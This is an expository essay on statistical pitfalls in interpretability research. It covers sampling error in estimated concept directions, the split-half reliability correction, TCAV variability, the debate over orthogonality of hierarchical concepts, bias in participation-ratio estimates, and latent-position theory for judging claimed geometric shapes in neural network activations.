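Suppose one team estimates a "truth" direction from statements about geography and a second team estimates one from statements about chemistry, each using 100 true and 100 false statements. The cosine between the two estimates is 0.55, an angle of 57 degrees, and the teams conclude that the network represents truth differently in the two subjects. With the numbers above, they would get this result even if the underlying direction were the same in both subjects. Repeating the study would not reveal the problem, because the cosine varies by only about 0.01 from one pair of samples to the next.

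The ordinary bootstrap makes the underestimate of the cosine worse. Each resampled average contains the original sampling error plus new error of about the same size, so the bootstrapped cosines centre on 0.38. An interval from their middle 95% excludes the true value of 1, and even the observed value of 0.55.

Split-half reliability, a method from psychological testing, corrects the problem. The researcher divides each dataset at random into halves with 50 examples per class, estimates the direction in each half, and takes the cosine between the halves. In the example, this is 100/(100 + 163.8) = 0.38. Because the halves are smaller than the full dataset, this understates the reliability of the full estimate. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), adjusts for the difference and gives 0.55. The last step is to divide the observed cosine between the two subjects by the square root of the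 product of their reliabilities:

corrected cosine = 0.55 / √(0.55 × 0.55) = 1.

If the true cosine were 0.8, the observed cosine would be 0.44, and the correction would bring it back to 0.8. With 100 examples per class, the corrected cosine here has a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is small enough to distinguish identical directions from ones with a cosine of 0.9. With ten per class, the standard deviation is about 0.2, which is too large to distinguish them even after correction. Corrected values can also exceed 1 by chance. It is better to report these values as they are than to round them down to 1. It also helps to average over many random splits.

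The method requires the errors to be independent. If several examples are paraphrases of one statement, they belong in the same half. Sharing a comparison set between concepts also makes their errors dependent. Suppose two concepts are orthogonal, but the researcher subtracts the same average of 100 neutral sentences from both. The error in that average, with a squared length of 41, enters both directions and produces a cosine of 41/181.9 = 0.23 between them. Using separate neutral sentences for each concept removes this shared error.

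Testing a direction on a second dataset helps distinguish sampling error from a real difference between the datasets, because sampling error alone would lower accuracy equally on both. The probes in *The Confidence Manifold* had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.97 on new questions from the same dataset, but only 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Noise in the estimated direction can't explain this gap, so the datasets differ in which directions separate correct from incorrect answers. Training on several datasets together raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters, which suggests that a shared direction also exists.

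### Concept activation vectors

Image researchers met this problem early. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a linear classifier to separate a network's activations for photographs of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random photographs. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step along this vector raises the network's output for "zebra". A score near 0.5 means no consistent effect. The random photographs differ between runs, so the same analysis can give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

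In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that their 1/N rule for differences of means, where N is the number of random examples, also holds for logistic regression and support vector machines. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models agree with the rule. In their comparison on tabular data, the difference of means was the most stable method for a given computing time.

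The rule treats the concept examples as fixed, but they are usually the scarce ones. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50. In the worked example, 50 concept examples and an unlimited supply of random ones leave an error with a squared length of 4,096/50 = 81.9, the same as with 100 examples of each. Repeated runs with the same 50 photographs would give almost identical vectors, while vectors from two different sets of 50 would have a cosine of 0.55. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues that vectors for the same concept can have low cosines when they come from different datasets. Some of that disagreement may be sampling error, and comparing split halves would show how much.

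Unlike the variance of the vectors, the variance of TCAV scores fell at first as N grew and then levelled off in many settings. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to zebra photographs whose true sensitivity is at or near zero. Whether such a photograph counts as positive depends on the error in the vector, however small that error is. These photographs also tend to change sign together because they all depend on the same vector. Averaging the scores of s separate runs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using a fixed supply of random examples in one large run to estimate the vector, but dividing it among several modest runs to estimate the score. Photographs with no sensitivity still count as positive about half the time in the averaged score, so a score that used only clearly non-zero sensitivities would be easier to interpret.

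Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware*, attribute unstable explanations to the high variance of importance scores that researchers estimate as single numbers. They propose a Bayesian estimate that accounts for the uncertainty, and report that it is more reliable and needs fewer labels. Such estimates usually become more stable by pulling noisy scores towards a prior guess. This is sensible for ranking concepts, but a small score may then reflect either a weak effect or little data.

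### Why near-orthogonality is weak evidence

Sampling error pulls cosines towards zero, and cosines between unrelated directions are also close to zero. If one direction is the first coordinate axis and the other is a random unit vector, their cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.016, and 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. A cosine of 0.02 between two concept directions is therefore within the range expected for random directions.

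This baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely. If activations vary mostly along a few axes, the standard deviation of the cosine is closer to one over the square root of the participation ratio, a soft count of dimensions. For a participation ratio of 100 it is 0.1, regardless of the layer's width. A cosine of 0.1 is then unremarkable, though it would be more than six standard deviations from zero if all directions were equally likely.

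A small sample can also hide a real relation. In the worked example, a true cosine of 0.3 shows up as about 0.03 when there are ten examples per class. To support a claim of orthogonality, a researcher should choose a margin beforehand, such as −0.1 to 0.1, and show that the whole confidence interval for the corrected cosine lies inside it. Failing to find a significant difference from zero is not enough, because a poor estimate would give the same result.

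### The case of hierarchical concepts

The best-known orthogonality claim about language models comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. In their account, using a concept vector to push a model towards "animal" should not change the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. They prove that if vectors with this property exist, the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

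Park and colleagues tested whether the difference between a category's vector and its parent category's vector is orthogonal to the parent's vector. They used the 2,048-dimensional vectors with which the model Gemma-2B scores each possible next token. They took 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words, from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. They first whitened the token vectors, which means transforming them to have mean zero and the same variance in every direction, and then estimated a vector for each category from its words. The cosines between the difference vectors and the parent vectors were close to 0, and results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were not close to 0, so the claim depends on the choice of inner product.

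Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these findings are trivial. They ran the original code on categories of emotions and on nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots looked much the same, even when random token vectors replaced the trained ones. Golechha and colleagues attribute this to high dimension and to whitening, which pushes token vectors towards orthogonality. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.022.

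Their criticism holds for another of Park and colleagues' findings, that the members of a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or its equivalent in higher dimensions). Any few points in general position form a simplex. In the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a reader who drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, but smaller ones. Sampling error would produce such simplices, because the average of n unrelated whitened vectors in d dimensions has a length of about √(d/n) rather than zero.

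High dimension does not explain why "child minus parent" is orthogonal to "parent". In high dimension, two unrelated vectors of equal length are nearly orthogonal, but the difference between them is not orthogonal to either, and its cosine with the one subtracted is about −0.71. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, the cosines were indeed far from 0.

A likelier cause of the orthogonality is that the child concept's words are also the parent's words. Golechha and colleagues give an example with six tokens in six dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal. Suppose tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". If each token vector has length 1 and the vector for "blegg" is the average of a, b and c, then its inner product with a and its own squared length are both 1/3. "Lant minus blegg" is therefore exactly orthogonal to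 "blegg", even though both concepts are made up. Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three vectors instead of the average, and this relation fails for the sum. Park and colleagues derive the same result for random vectors in an appendix.

Park conceded in a reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and described new ones. The cosines stayed near 0 when the token vectors were assigned to words at random, which confirmed the effect of nested word lists. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosines now moved to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 with the real ones. They conclude that the orthogonality reflects meaning. One of the critics acknowledged that the new shuffling controls were much better.

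The value of −0.2 comes from sampling error. The parent's squared length includes the error from all the words in its sample, whereas its inner product with the child includes only the error from words in both samples. For averages of random vectors, this mismatch gives a cosine of −0.24 when the child has half of the parent's words and −0.10 when it has a tenth. Real categories avoid this negative cosine because their words have something in common that outweighs the error. The control therefore shows that the category vectors are reproducible across samples of words, but not that the hierarchy has a special geometry.

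Arithmetic explains part of the remaining orthogonality. If each concept's vector is the average of its word vectors, and the children divide up all of the parent's words, then the average of the child vectors, weighted by size, is the parent vector. The inner products of "child minus parent" with "parent" must then have a weighted average of exactly zero, whatever the word vectors are. A made-up child of randomly chosen animal words would also pass the test. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimator than the average, but they describe the two as similar. The informative quantity is how far each child's inner product is from zero, and a suitable null would randomly reassign words among the children of the same parent.

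Their steering results show why departures matter. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by an average of only −0.06. But the reptile–mammal changes had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so these side effects cancelled in the average even though the odds for a typical pair changed by a factor of about three.

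The dispute about emotions also depended on estimation. Golechha and colleagues had plotted words for joy along the axis for sadness, found them centred on zero, and objected that opposites should not look orthogonal. Park pointed out that they had not estimated a vector for joy. When that vector is estimated, its cosine with the sadness vector is 0.22, ten times the standard deviation for random directions. The two vectors are clearly positively related in Gemma, perhaps because both word lists consist of emotion words.

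*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Nava and Wyart, reproduces the orthogonality with a word co-occurrence model, which also passes the 70% test. The model's cosines are close to 0 but not exactly 0, even without noise. A test with a large enough sample would therefore reject exact orthogonality, which is another reason to state a margin.

Nava and Wyart also had to deal with principal components that are hard to estimate individually. Their theory predicts that, in a small hierarchy of organisms, the split between birds and fish accounts for as much variance as the split between flowers and trees. Any rotation of these two directions within their plane is then an equally good pair of components, and a little noise determines which pair the software returns. Nava and Wyart therefore compare the whole subspace of the first k components with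 the predicted one, using the average squared cosine between them. For their hierarchies of 15 words, the baseline for random subspaces is k/15, so an agreement of 0.8 is well above chance for three components but no better than chance for twelve.

### Estimating dimension

The participation ratio, (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), has a bias that comes from squaring noisy quantities. The denominator equals the average squared inner product over all pairs of centred inputs, and in a sample of n inputs, n of the n² pairs match an input with itself. Each of these contributes roughly the square of the total variance, however many dimensions the data fill. This raises the denominator, and the result is approximately

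1/(estimated ratio) = 1/(true ratio) + 1/n.

If data have equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, the true participation ratio is 4,096, but a sample of 1,024 inputs gives an estimate of 1/(1/4,096 + 1/1,024), or about 819. The estimate cannot exceed the number of inputs, so a published value close to that number mostly reflects the sample size.

Using the same inputs for every layer does not make the comparison fair. With 500 inputs, layers whose true ratios are 1,000 and 200 would appear to have ratios of 333 and 143, so a fivefold difference shrinks to a little over twofold. Comparing categories with different numbers of examples can even reverse the ranking.

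Leaving out pairs that match an input with itself removes most of the bias. Chun and colleagues' 2025 correction builds on this idea and also accounts for recording only some of a layer's units, as brain studies do. They found that the corrected estimate hardly changed with sample size, both in brain data and in a language model. A reader can roughly correct a published figure by solving the formula above for the true ratio, which turns 819 back into 4,096.

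The correction magnifies any remaining random error. In this example, an error of 1 in the uncorrected figure changes the corrected one by 25. For a true ratio of 100 and 2,000 inputs, the factor is only 1.1. A good rule is to collect several times as many inputs as the dimension one expects to find, and to check that the corrected estimate changes little when one uses half of them. The ordinary bootstrap fails again, because duplicated inputs act like additional self-pairs. In the first example, it would centre on about 455, below the biased estimate of 819 and much further below the true value. Subsamples drawn without replacement avoid the duplicates, provided that the researcher corrects each estimate for the size of its subsample.

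Even an unbiased estimate of the participation ratio may not measure the kind of dimension a claim is about. If one direction holds half of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the ratio is about 4. Points spread evenly around a circle have a ratio of 2, although one coordinate, the angle, is enough to locate each of them. Estimators based on nearest-neighbour distances are designed to estimate the number of coordinates needed, and would give about 1 for the circle.

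Cho and colleagues separate these senses in their study of correct and incorrect answers. They use a nearest-neighbour estimate for the cloud as a whole. To find the number of dimensions useful for classification, they project the activations onto the directions that vary most closely with the labels, and accuracy peaks at two to eight dimensions. They also look for the smallest subspace in which swapping activations between a correct and an incorrect answer flips the model's prediction, and find that it has at most five dimensions. On GPT-2, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the additional directions carry no information about correctness. These directions may instead carry too little information to estimate from the available labels. In that case the peak would move to a higher dimension with more labels,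 and repeating the analysis with half the labels could reveal this shift.

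## What latent-position models guarantee

A claim that a neural network arranges the years along a curve depends on the positions of all the years at once, so an interval for a single direction can't settle it. Statisticians who study networks of people or brain cells have a related problem. They observe which items are linked and estimate each item's latent position, an unobserved vector that governs how it relates to the others. Under certain models, they have proved how accurate these estimates are. These theorems come closest to guaranteeing the accuracy of an estimated geometry, but activations meet only some of their assumptions.

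### Recovering positions from links

In a random dot product graph, each of n items has a latent position in d dimensions. The probability of a link between two items is the dot product of their positions (the products of matching coordinates, added up). Suppose A is at (0.8, 0.2), B at (0.7, 0.4) and C at (0.1, 0.7). Then A and B are linked with probability 0.64, A and C with 0.22, and B and C with 0.35. Given the positions, the links are independent of each other.

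Athreya, Fishkind and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical inference on random dot product graphs*, survey the theory of a simple estimator, the adjacency spectral embedding. It has four steps:

1. Write the links as a table with n rows and n columns, with a 1 where two items have a link and a 0 elsewhere.
2. Find the d largest eigenvalues of the table, ignoring signs, and their eigenvectors. (An eigenvector is a list of n numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.)
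3. Give each eigenvector length 1, then multiply it by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.
4. Put the resulting lists side by side as columns. Row i is the estimated position of item i.

If the table held the link probabilities, these steps would return the positions exactly, apart from a rotation. The observed table equals the probabilities plus noise from the coin flips. If each item links to a fixed share of the others, the eigenvalues from the positions grow in proportion to n, while the largest eigenvalue from the noise grows only as √n. With enough items, the eigenvalues from the positions are therefore much larger than those from the noise.

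Even unlimited data can determine the positions only up to rotation and reflection, because rotating or reflecting them all together leaves every dot product, and therefore every link probability, unchanged. Lengths, angles and distances between positions are still well defined, but individual coordinates are not, so an interval for "the third coordinate of item 12" is meaningful only once the researcher has fixed a convention for the axes. Du and Tang (2021), in *Hypothesis testing for equality of latent positions in random graphs*, use a more general model in which some coordinates count negatively in the dot product, so that dissimilar items can be likely to link. That model fits more kinds of data but leaves more undetermined, because some of the transformations that preserve its link probabilities change distances.

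### The accuracy of an estimated position

Athreya and colleagues' consistency theorem concerns the worst-placed item. With probability approaching 1 as n grows, some rotation brings every estimated position to within

C √d (log n)² / √δ

of the true one, where C is a constant and δ is the largest expected number of links that any item has. If items link to a fixed share of the others, δ is proportional to n, so the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The theorem requires δ to grow faster than the fourth power of log n. It also requires the smallest of the d eigenvalues that come from the positions to stay at or above a fixed fraction of δ, so that no dimension fades into the noise.

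A bound that covers every item is useful for shapes, because one badly misplaced point can close a gap or create a false loop. It does not provide an interval, though. For that, Athreya and colleagues give a central limit theorem for a single item. Suppose the positions are independent draws from some distribution. For an item at x, the estimate (after rotation) is approximately normal around x with covariance Σ(x)/n, where

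Σ(x) = Δ⁻¹ E[(x·X)(1 − x·X) XXᵀ] Δ⁻¹ and Δ = E[XXᵀ].

X is the position of a randomly drawn item, E is the average over such draws, and XXᵀ is the d-by-d table of products of X's coordinates. The factor (x·X)(1 − x·X) is the variance of the coin flip between the two items. Δ measures how far the items' positions extend in each direction. In directions where they extend little, the inverse of Δ is large and the estimate is imprecise.

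As an example, take 1,000 items that all have the one-dimensional position 0.5. Every pair has a link with probability 0.25. In this case Δ is 0.25 and the formula reduces to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The standard error of one estimated position is √(0.75/1,000) = 0.027, and a 95% interval extends about 0.054 either way. (In one dimension, the only ambiguity is the sign, and the usual convention is to make the positions positive.)

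Counting links gives the same answer. An item has 250 links on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 13.7. In this example the embedding amounts to dividing each item's number of links by 500, so an item with 270 links gets the position 0.54, and the standard deviation of a position is 13.7/500 = 0.027. Each added item provides another observation about every other item's position, so adding items makes each position more accurate.

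The interval applies to one item chosen in advance. Across all 1,000 items, about 50 intervals will miss the true position. A Bonferroni correction for all the items widens the interval to about ±0.11, and a claim about the whole arrangement needs an interval closer to that width.

### Testing whether two items share a position

A researcher might want to know whether two items, such as "sofa" and "couch", have the same latent position. Du and Tang compare the squared distance between the two estimates with the distance that sampling error would produce:

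T = n (x̂ᵢ − x̂ⱼ)ᵀ (Σ̂ᵢ + Σ̂ⱼ)⁻¹ (x̂ᵢ − x̂ⱼ),

where x̂ᵢ and x̂ⱼ are the estimated positions and the Σ̂s are their covariances, computed by putting the estimated positions into a formula like the one above. If the true positions are equal, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The unknown rotation does not matter, because it affects both estimates and their covariances in the same way.

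Suppose two items in the example have estimated positions of 0.54 and 0.46. T is then 1,000 × 0.08² / 1.5 = 4.3, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one dimension, and the p-value is 0.04. In effect, the test compares 270 links with 230. The true positions would have to be about 0.11 apart for the test to detect a difference 80% of the time, so a failure to reject is weak evidence that two items have the same position.

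Du and Tang also provide a version of their test that checks only whether two positions point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. They tried both versions on pairs from a network of US political blogs labeled liberal or conservative. The test for equal positions rejected about two thirds of the pairs from the same camp (a specificity of 0.335), while the test for equal directions rejected only about a quarter. The rejections of equal positions may have been correct, because a popular blog links to more blogs than an obscure one in the same camp and so has a longer position vector. But a researcher who read each rejection as a difference in politics would often have been mistaken. Activation vectors can also differ in length for reasons unrelated to the concept under study, so a claim that two items "share a representation" should specify whether length counts.

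### From links to activations

Most studies of representations start from a table of activations rather than a set of links. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, extend the approach to such tables with what they call the latent metric space model. Each item i has a hidden value Zᵢ, drawn at random from a set with a distance defined on it, and each of p measured features is a random function of that value:

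Yᵢⱼ = Xⱼ(Zᵢ) + σEᵢⱼ.

Yᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for item i, Xⱼ is the function for feature j, and E is noise with variance 1. One example is a set of photographs of a car, taken every 5 degrees around a circle. The hidden value is the camera's angle, and the features are the 110,592 pixels, each of which brightens and darkens as the camera moves. In their first three principal components, the photographs form a bent and twisted loop. For a language model, the hidden value might be a year and the features a layer's 4,096 units.

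Averaging over features connects the latent metric model to the random dot product graph. For two hidden values z and z′, f(z, z′) is the expected product Xⱼ(z)Xⱼ(z′), averaged over the features. Under mild conditions, each value z has a vector φ(z) such that f(z, z′) is the dot product of φ(z) and φ(z′). These vectors correspond to the latent positions. An item's principal component scores (its coordinates along the components), divided by √p, equal its spectral embedding computed from the table of dot products between items. Each dot product is estimated by averaging p noisy products in the latent metric model, rather than from one coin flip as in the random dot product graph.

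Whiteley and colleagues prove that, after a rotation, the largest distance between any item's scaled scores and its φ(Zᵢ) goes to zero as n and p/n both grow without limit. The theorem requires the features to be independent and the φ vectors to fit in a known, finite number of dimensions. They also prove that the set of φ vectors has the same topology as the set of hidden values, provided that for any two different values z and z′ there is a third value w with f(z, w) ≠ f(z′, w). φ may stretch or bend the set of hidden values, but it doesn't tear it or merge different values. A circle of camera angles must therefore appear as a closed loop that never crosses itself. Preserving distances as well requires a stronger condition on f, like the one Modell and colleagues use for years and colours.

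The theorem covers scores computed from raw activations, but most studies subtract the average activation first. This centring shifts every φ vector by the same amount, so it does not change the shape, but it makes the items slightly dependent on one another. The theorem therefore does not automatically apply to centred scores.

### How many inputs and how many features

The theorem requires p/n to grow, which is awkward for a trained network because its width, p, is fixed. With 4,096 units, p/n is about 4 for 1,000 inputs and 0.4 for 10,000, so collecting more data would take the study further from the theorem's conditions. Whiteley and colleagues simulated this case by drawing data from three clusters and increasing n while keeping p fixed. The error in the distances fell quickly at first, then rose slowly and levelled off. The three clusters stayed clearly visible but stopped shrinking,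 and only a larger p made them tighter. Adding inputs therefore fills in the shape, but reducing the error in each point eventually requires more features.

Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, replace the condition on p/n with a much weaker one. They define the ambient intrinsic dimension, p_int, as the total variance of an item's feature vector divided by its variance in the most variable direction. The largest error in the cosines between items then shrinks at the rate

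√(log n / p_int),

so it is enough for p_int to be much larger than the logarithm of the number of items. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 inputs raises log n only from 6.9 to 9.2. If p_int were 4,096, the expression would rise from 0.041 to 0.047, and if p_int were 100, from 0.26 to 0.30. These figures show how the error scales, not how large it is, because the theorem leaves an unknown constant in front.

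The same theory also holds when features are correlated, although p_int is then smaller, and when the hidden values are fixed points chosen by the researcher. These extensions require the features and the noise to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer. With heavier tails, the error shrinks more slowly. Sansford and colleagues applied these ideas to recordings of about 150 grid cells (brain cells that fire at regularly spaced locations) at 15,000 moments while a rat moved around an enclosure. Although there were a hundred times as many moments as cells, the analysis reproduced an earlier finding that the cells' activity lies near a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

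The width of a layer is only an upper limit on p_int. A researcher can't calculate p_int from a single cloud of activations, because the variance in its definition describes how one item's vector would change if all the feature functions were drawn again. In one of Sansford and colleagues' simulations, p_int is 20 although the noise-free cloud lies in three dimensions, so the cloud's participation ratio would be at most 3. For a trained network, the nearest equivalent of drawing the features again is training with a new seed. Anyone who relies on the condition for a single network has to assume that p_int is large.

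Noise also adds a bias that a larger p_int does not remove. It makes each squared distance between two items, divided by p, too large by about 2σ². Suppose one pair is 1 unit apart, another is 2 units apart, and 2σ² is 3. The squared distances of 1 and 4 become 4 and 7, so the second pair appears 1.3 times as far apart as the first instead of twice as far. Projecting onto the leading principal components removes most of this bias, because the noise spreads over all p directions and the projection keeps only a few.

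### Whether activations fit the assumptions

The random dot product graph assumes that each link is drawn at random, independently of the others given the positions. A common way to turn activations into a graph is to link each input to its nearest neighbours, or to link pairs whose cosine exceeds a threshold. Running the same inputs through the network again gives the same graph, so the standard error of 0.027 in the worked example would describe randomness that does not exist. The links also constrain one another, because if A is very close to B and B is very close to C, then A can't be far from C. The model suits data better when every pair gets its own noisy measurement, for example when a researcher asks a language model separately about each pair of concepts and samples one answer. Even then, the answers must be independent given the positions.

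An activation is a fixed function of its input, so the "noise" in the latent metric model has to represent variation that the claim ignores, such as the other words in a sentence that mentions a year. Both versions of the theory assume that this noise is independent across coordinates, which lets it average out. But a change of topic or grammar is more likely to move many units together.

Noise concentrated in a few shared directions can distort dot products much more than independent noise. Suppose the noise has a total variance of 4,096. If it is spread independently over 4,096 coordinates, the random error it adds to the scaled dot product of two inputs has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 0.016. If the same variance lies in ten shared directions, the standard deviation is 1/√10 = 0.32, twenty times as large. Principal component analysis may then treat those ten directions as the main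 structure. Using one template for all the values, as Modell and colleagues did with colours, removes much of this variation.

The theorems for links and for principal component scores assume that the researcher knows the rank, meaning how many dimensions to keep. In practice the researcher has to choose, and the wrong choice can change the topology. Whiteley and colleagues simulated 4,000 points whose hidden values lay on a torus, which has two circular holes. The first six components mainly reflected the angle around one circle, and the angle around the other appeared clearly only in components seven to nine. An automatic analysis found one hole when it used three components and both when it used 20. Many interpretability studies plot two or three components, and no interval computed within those components would show that a component is missing.

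Each added component brings in noise, so keeping more is not always better. Whiteley and colleagues suggest splitting the inputs in half, projecting one half onto its own leading components, and choosing the number of components that brings the projected half closest to the other half, which is left unprojected. They advise against the popular "elbow" rule, which stops where the eigenvalues level off, because it tended to keep too few components.

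Whiteley and colleagues' theorem treats the hidden values as a random sample, but researchers usually pick a list, such as the seven days of the week. Sansford and colleagues' version allows hand-picked values. Having only seven points is a bigger problem. As a set of separate values, the days have no shape, so "the same topology" means only that the network gives them seven different representations, and any arrangement of seven distinct points would meet that condition. The theorem can support a claim about a loop only if the days are samples from an underlying continuous cycle and lie close enough together to trace it. A hundred consecutive years are much better suited to this kind of argument.

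The choice of inputs also affects which components come first. If a researcher includes 90 years from the twentieth century and ten from the Middle Ages, the leading components will mostly describe the twentieth century. This choice changes a plot of the first two components but not the dot products between the φ vectors.

### Coverage at the sample size of a study

Even when the assumptions hold, a theorem about growing n does not establish how often an interval covers the truth at a particular n. In the worked example, the consistency bound with C set to 1 is about 3, six times the length of the positions, while the largest error among the 1,000 items would typically be about 0.09. The graph would need more than 200 million items for the bound to fall to 0.05. Athreya and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an earlier bound on the share of misclassified items is around a million,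 although a share can't exceed 1. Such bounds can establish that the error vanishes as n grows, and at what rate, but they are of little use for error bars.

The central limit theorem gives realistic error bars only when n is large enough for every dimension to be distinguishable from the noise. Athreya and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two groups containing 60% and 40% of the items. The link probability is 0.5 within the smaller group and 0.42 for all other pairs. The groups differ so little that the second dimension is weak. The table below shows how well the embedding recovers that dimension, based on standard approximations for large random matrices.

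| Items | Second eigenvalue due to the positions | Largest eigenvalue due to noise | Cosine between the estimated and true second eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 31 | 0.54 |
| 2,000 | 37 | 44 | 0.80 |
| 4,000 | 74 | 63 | 0.91 |
| 16,000 | 298 | 125 | 0.98 |

With 1,000 items, the second coordinate is mostly noise, and the theoretical covariance would be a poor guide to its error. In Athreya and colleagues' simulations of 2,000 to 16,000 items, the observed covariances moved closer to the theoretical ones as the number of items grew. How many items are enough therefore depends on the weakest dimension that a claim relies on.

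Du and Tang checked their tests by simulation, with 3,100 items and 500 simulated graphs per setting. A test at the 5% level should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. The test for equal positions did so 4.0% to 6.8% of the time across eight settings, which is within chance variation for 500 repetitions. The test for equal directions did so 3.8% to 8.2% of the time. The highest rate is more than three standard errors above 5%, so this test may reject slightly too often in some settings.

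A researcher can run the same kind of check for a particular study. They estimate the positions, treat those estimates as the truth, and simulate several hundred graphs of the same size from them. They then re-estimate the positions in each graph and count how often the intervals contain the values used in the simulation. With 500 simulations, the estimated coverage has a standard error of about one percentage point.

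This check is only as reliable as the model that generates the simulated data. Suppose the 1,000 items in the worked example are 100 concepts with ten paraphrases each, and all the paraphrases of a concept link to the same items. Each item's position is then estimated from 100 independent coin flips instead of 1,000. The true standard error is 0.087, and the interval of ±0.054 covers the true position about 44% of the time. A simulation that drew every link independently would still show coverage close to 95%. Treating the 100 concepts as the items would give a valid interval of ±0.17.

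## Testing a claimed curve, loop or distance structure

The theorems on latent positions describe when estimation preserves a shape, but a researcher with one set of activations still has to check that the claimed shape is there. The evidence needed depends on how much the researcher claims: that the values lie in the right order, that the shape closes into a loop, or that distances along it match the concept's own distances.

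### How short steps add up to a distance

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley's theory of representation manifolds covers all of these claims. In the theory, a feature is a metric space, which is a set of values with distances between them. This definition covers continuous ranges such as hue, a single value (the feature is simply present), and a tree of categories with distances measured along the branches.

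The first hypothesis is that the map φ from values to representations is continuous and one-to-one, where each φ(z) is a vector of length 1. If the set of values is closed and bounded, this implies that the representations have the same topology as the values.

Their other hypothesis concerns only nearby values. It says that the cosine similarity between φ(z) and φ(z′) is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between z and z′, and that g falls as d² rises from zero. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2(1 − cosine). Near zero, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², where the slope g′(0) is negative, so

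‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d(z, z′).

Every short step between representations is therefore the same multiple of the step between values. Adding up the steps gives the theorem that the length of any path through the representations is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path through the values. The behaviour of g at larger distances does not affect this ratio. For example, if the cosine between the representations of two nearby years falls as 1 − 0.005d², where d is the number of years between them, each year adds √0.01 = 0.1 units to the length of the curve and each decade adds 1 unit.

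### The checks on colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues took representations of colours and dates from OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, which turns a text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. They took representations of years from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, after a sparse autoencoder had isolated the directions related to years. To estimate distances along each shape, they linked every point to its K nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path between points through these links. They chose the smallest K that kept the graph connected, which was 10 for the years.

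They checked the order of the years by sorting the points by path length from the average representation of 1900. They report a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.97. The Kendall value means that about 1.5% of pairs are in the wrong order.

To check distances, they compared cosine similarity with squared distance between values, using Chatterjee's coefficient, which is 1 if one quantity is an exact function of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They also compared path length with distance between values, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the points fall exactly on a rising straight line.

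The years failed the isometry test on the ordinary calendar scale, because recent years were further apart on the curve than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), choosing 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Chatterjee's coefficient was now 0.84 and the Pearson correlation 0.99. The rank correlations did not change, because the logarithm keeps the years in order. Modell and colleagues consider an isometry plausible for dates around the yearly cycle, where the Pearson correlation was 0.97, and weakly plausible for colours.

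The text embeddings matched a simple circle only after projection onto their first few principal components, and the remaining components often had clear structure of their own. Modell and colleagues also removed pale and very bright colours, names that might refer to fruits or gemstones, and some other outliers. The claim about colours therefore covers only the names they kept, in that projection.

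### An interval for 4,950 pairs

Modell and colleagues do not give intervals for these correlations. A hundred years form 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, but each year belongs to 99 of them. If the representation of 1943 is misplaced, all 99 distances from it to the other years are wrong.

Suppose each of the 100 years has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in each pair's distance is the sum of its two years' errors. The average error over all pairs is then twice the average of the yearly errors, so its standard error is 2/√100 = 0.2. Treating the 4,950 pairs as independent would give √2/√4,950 ≈ 0.02, which is ten times too small.

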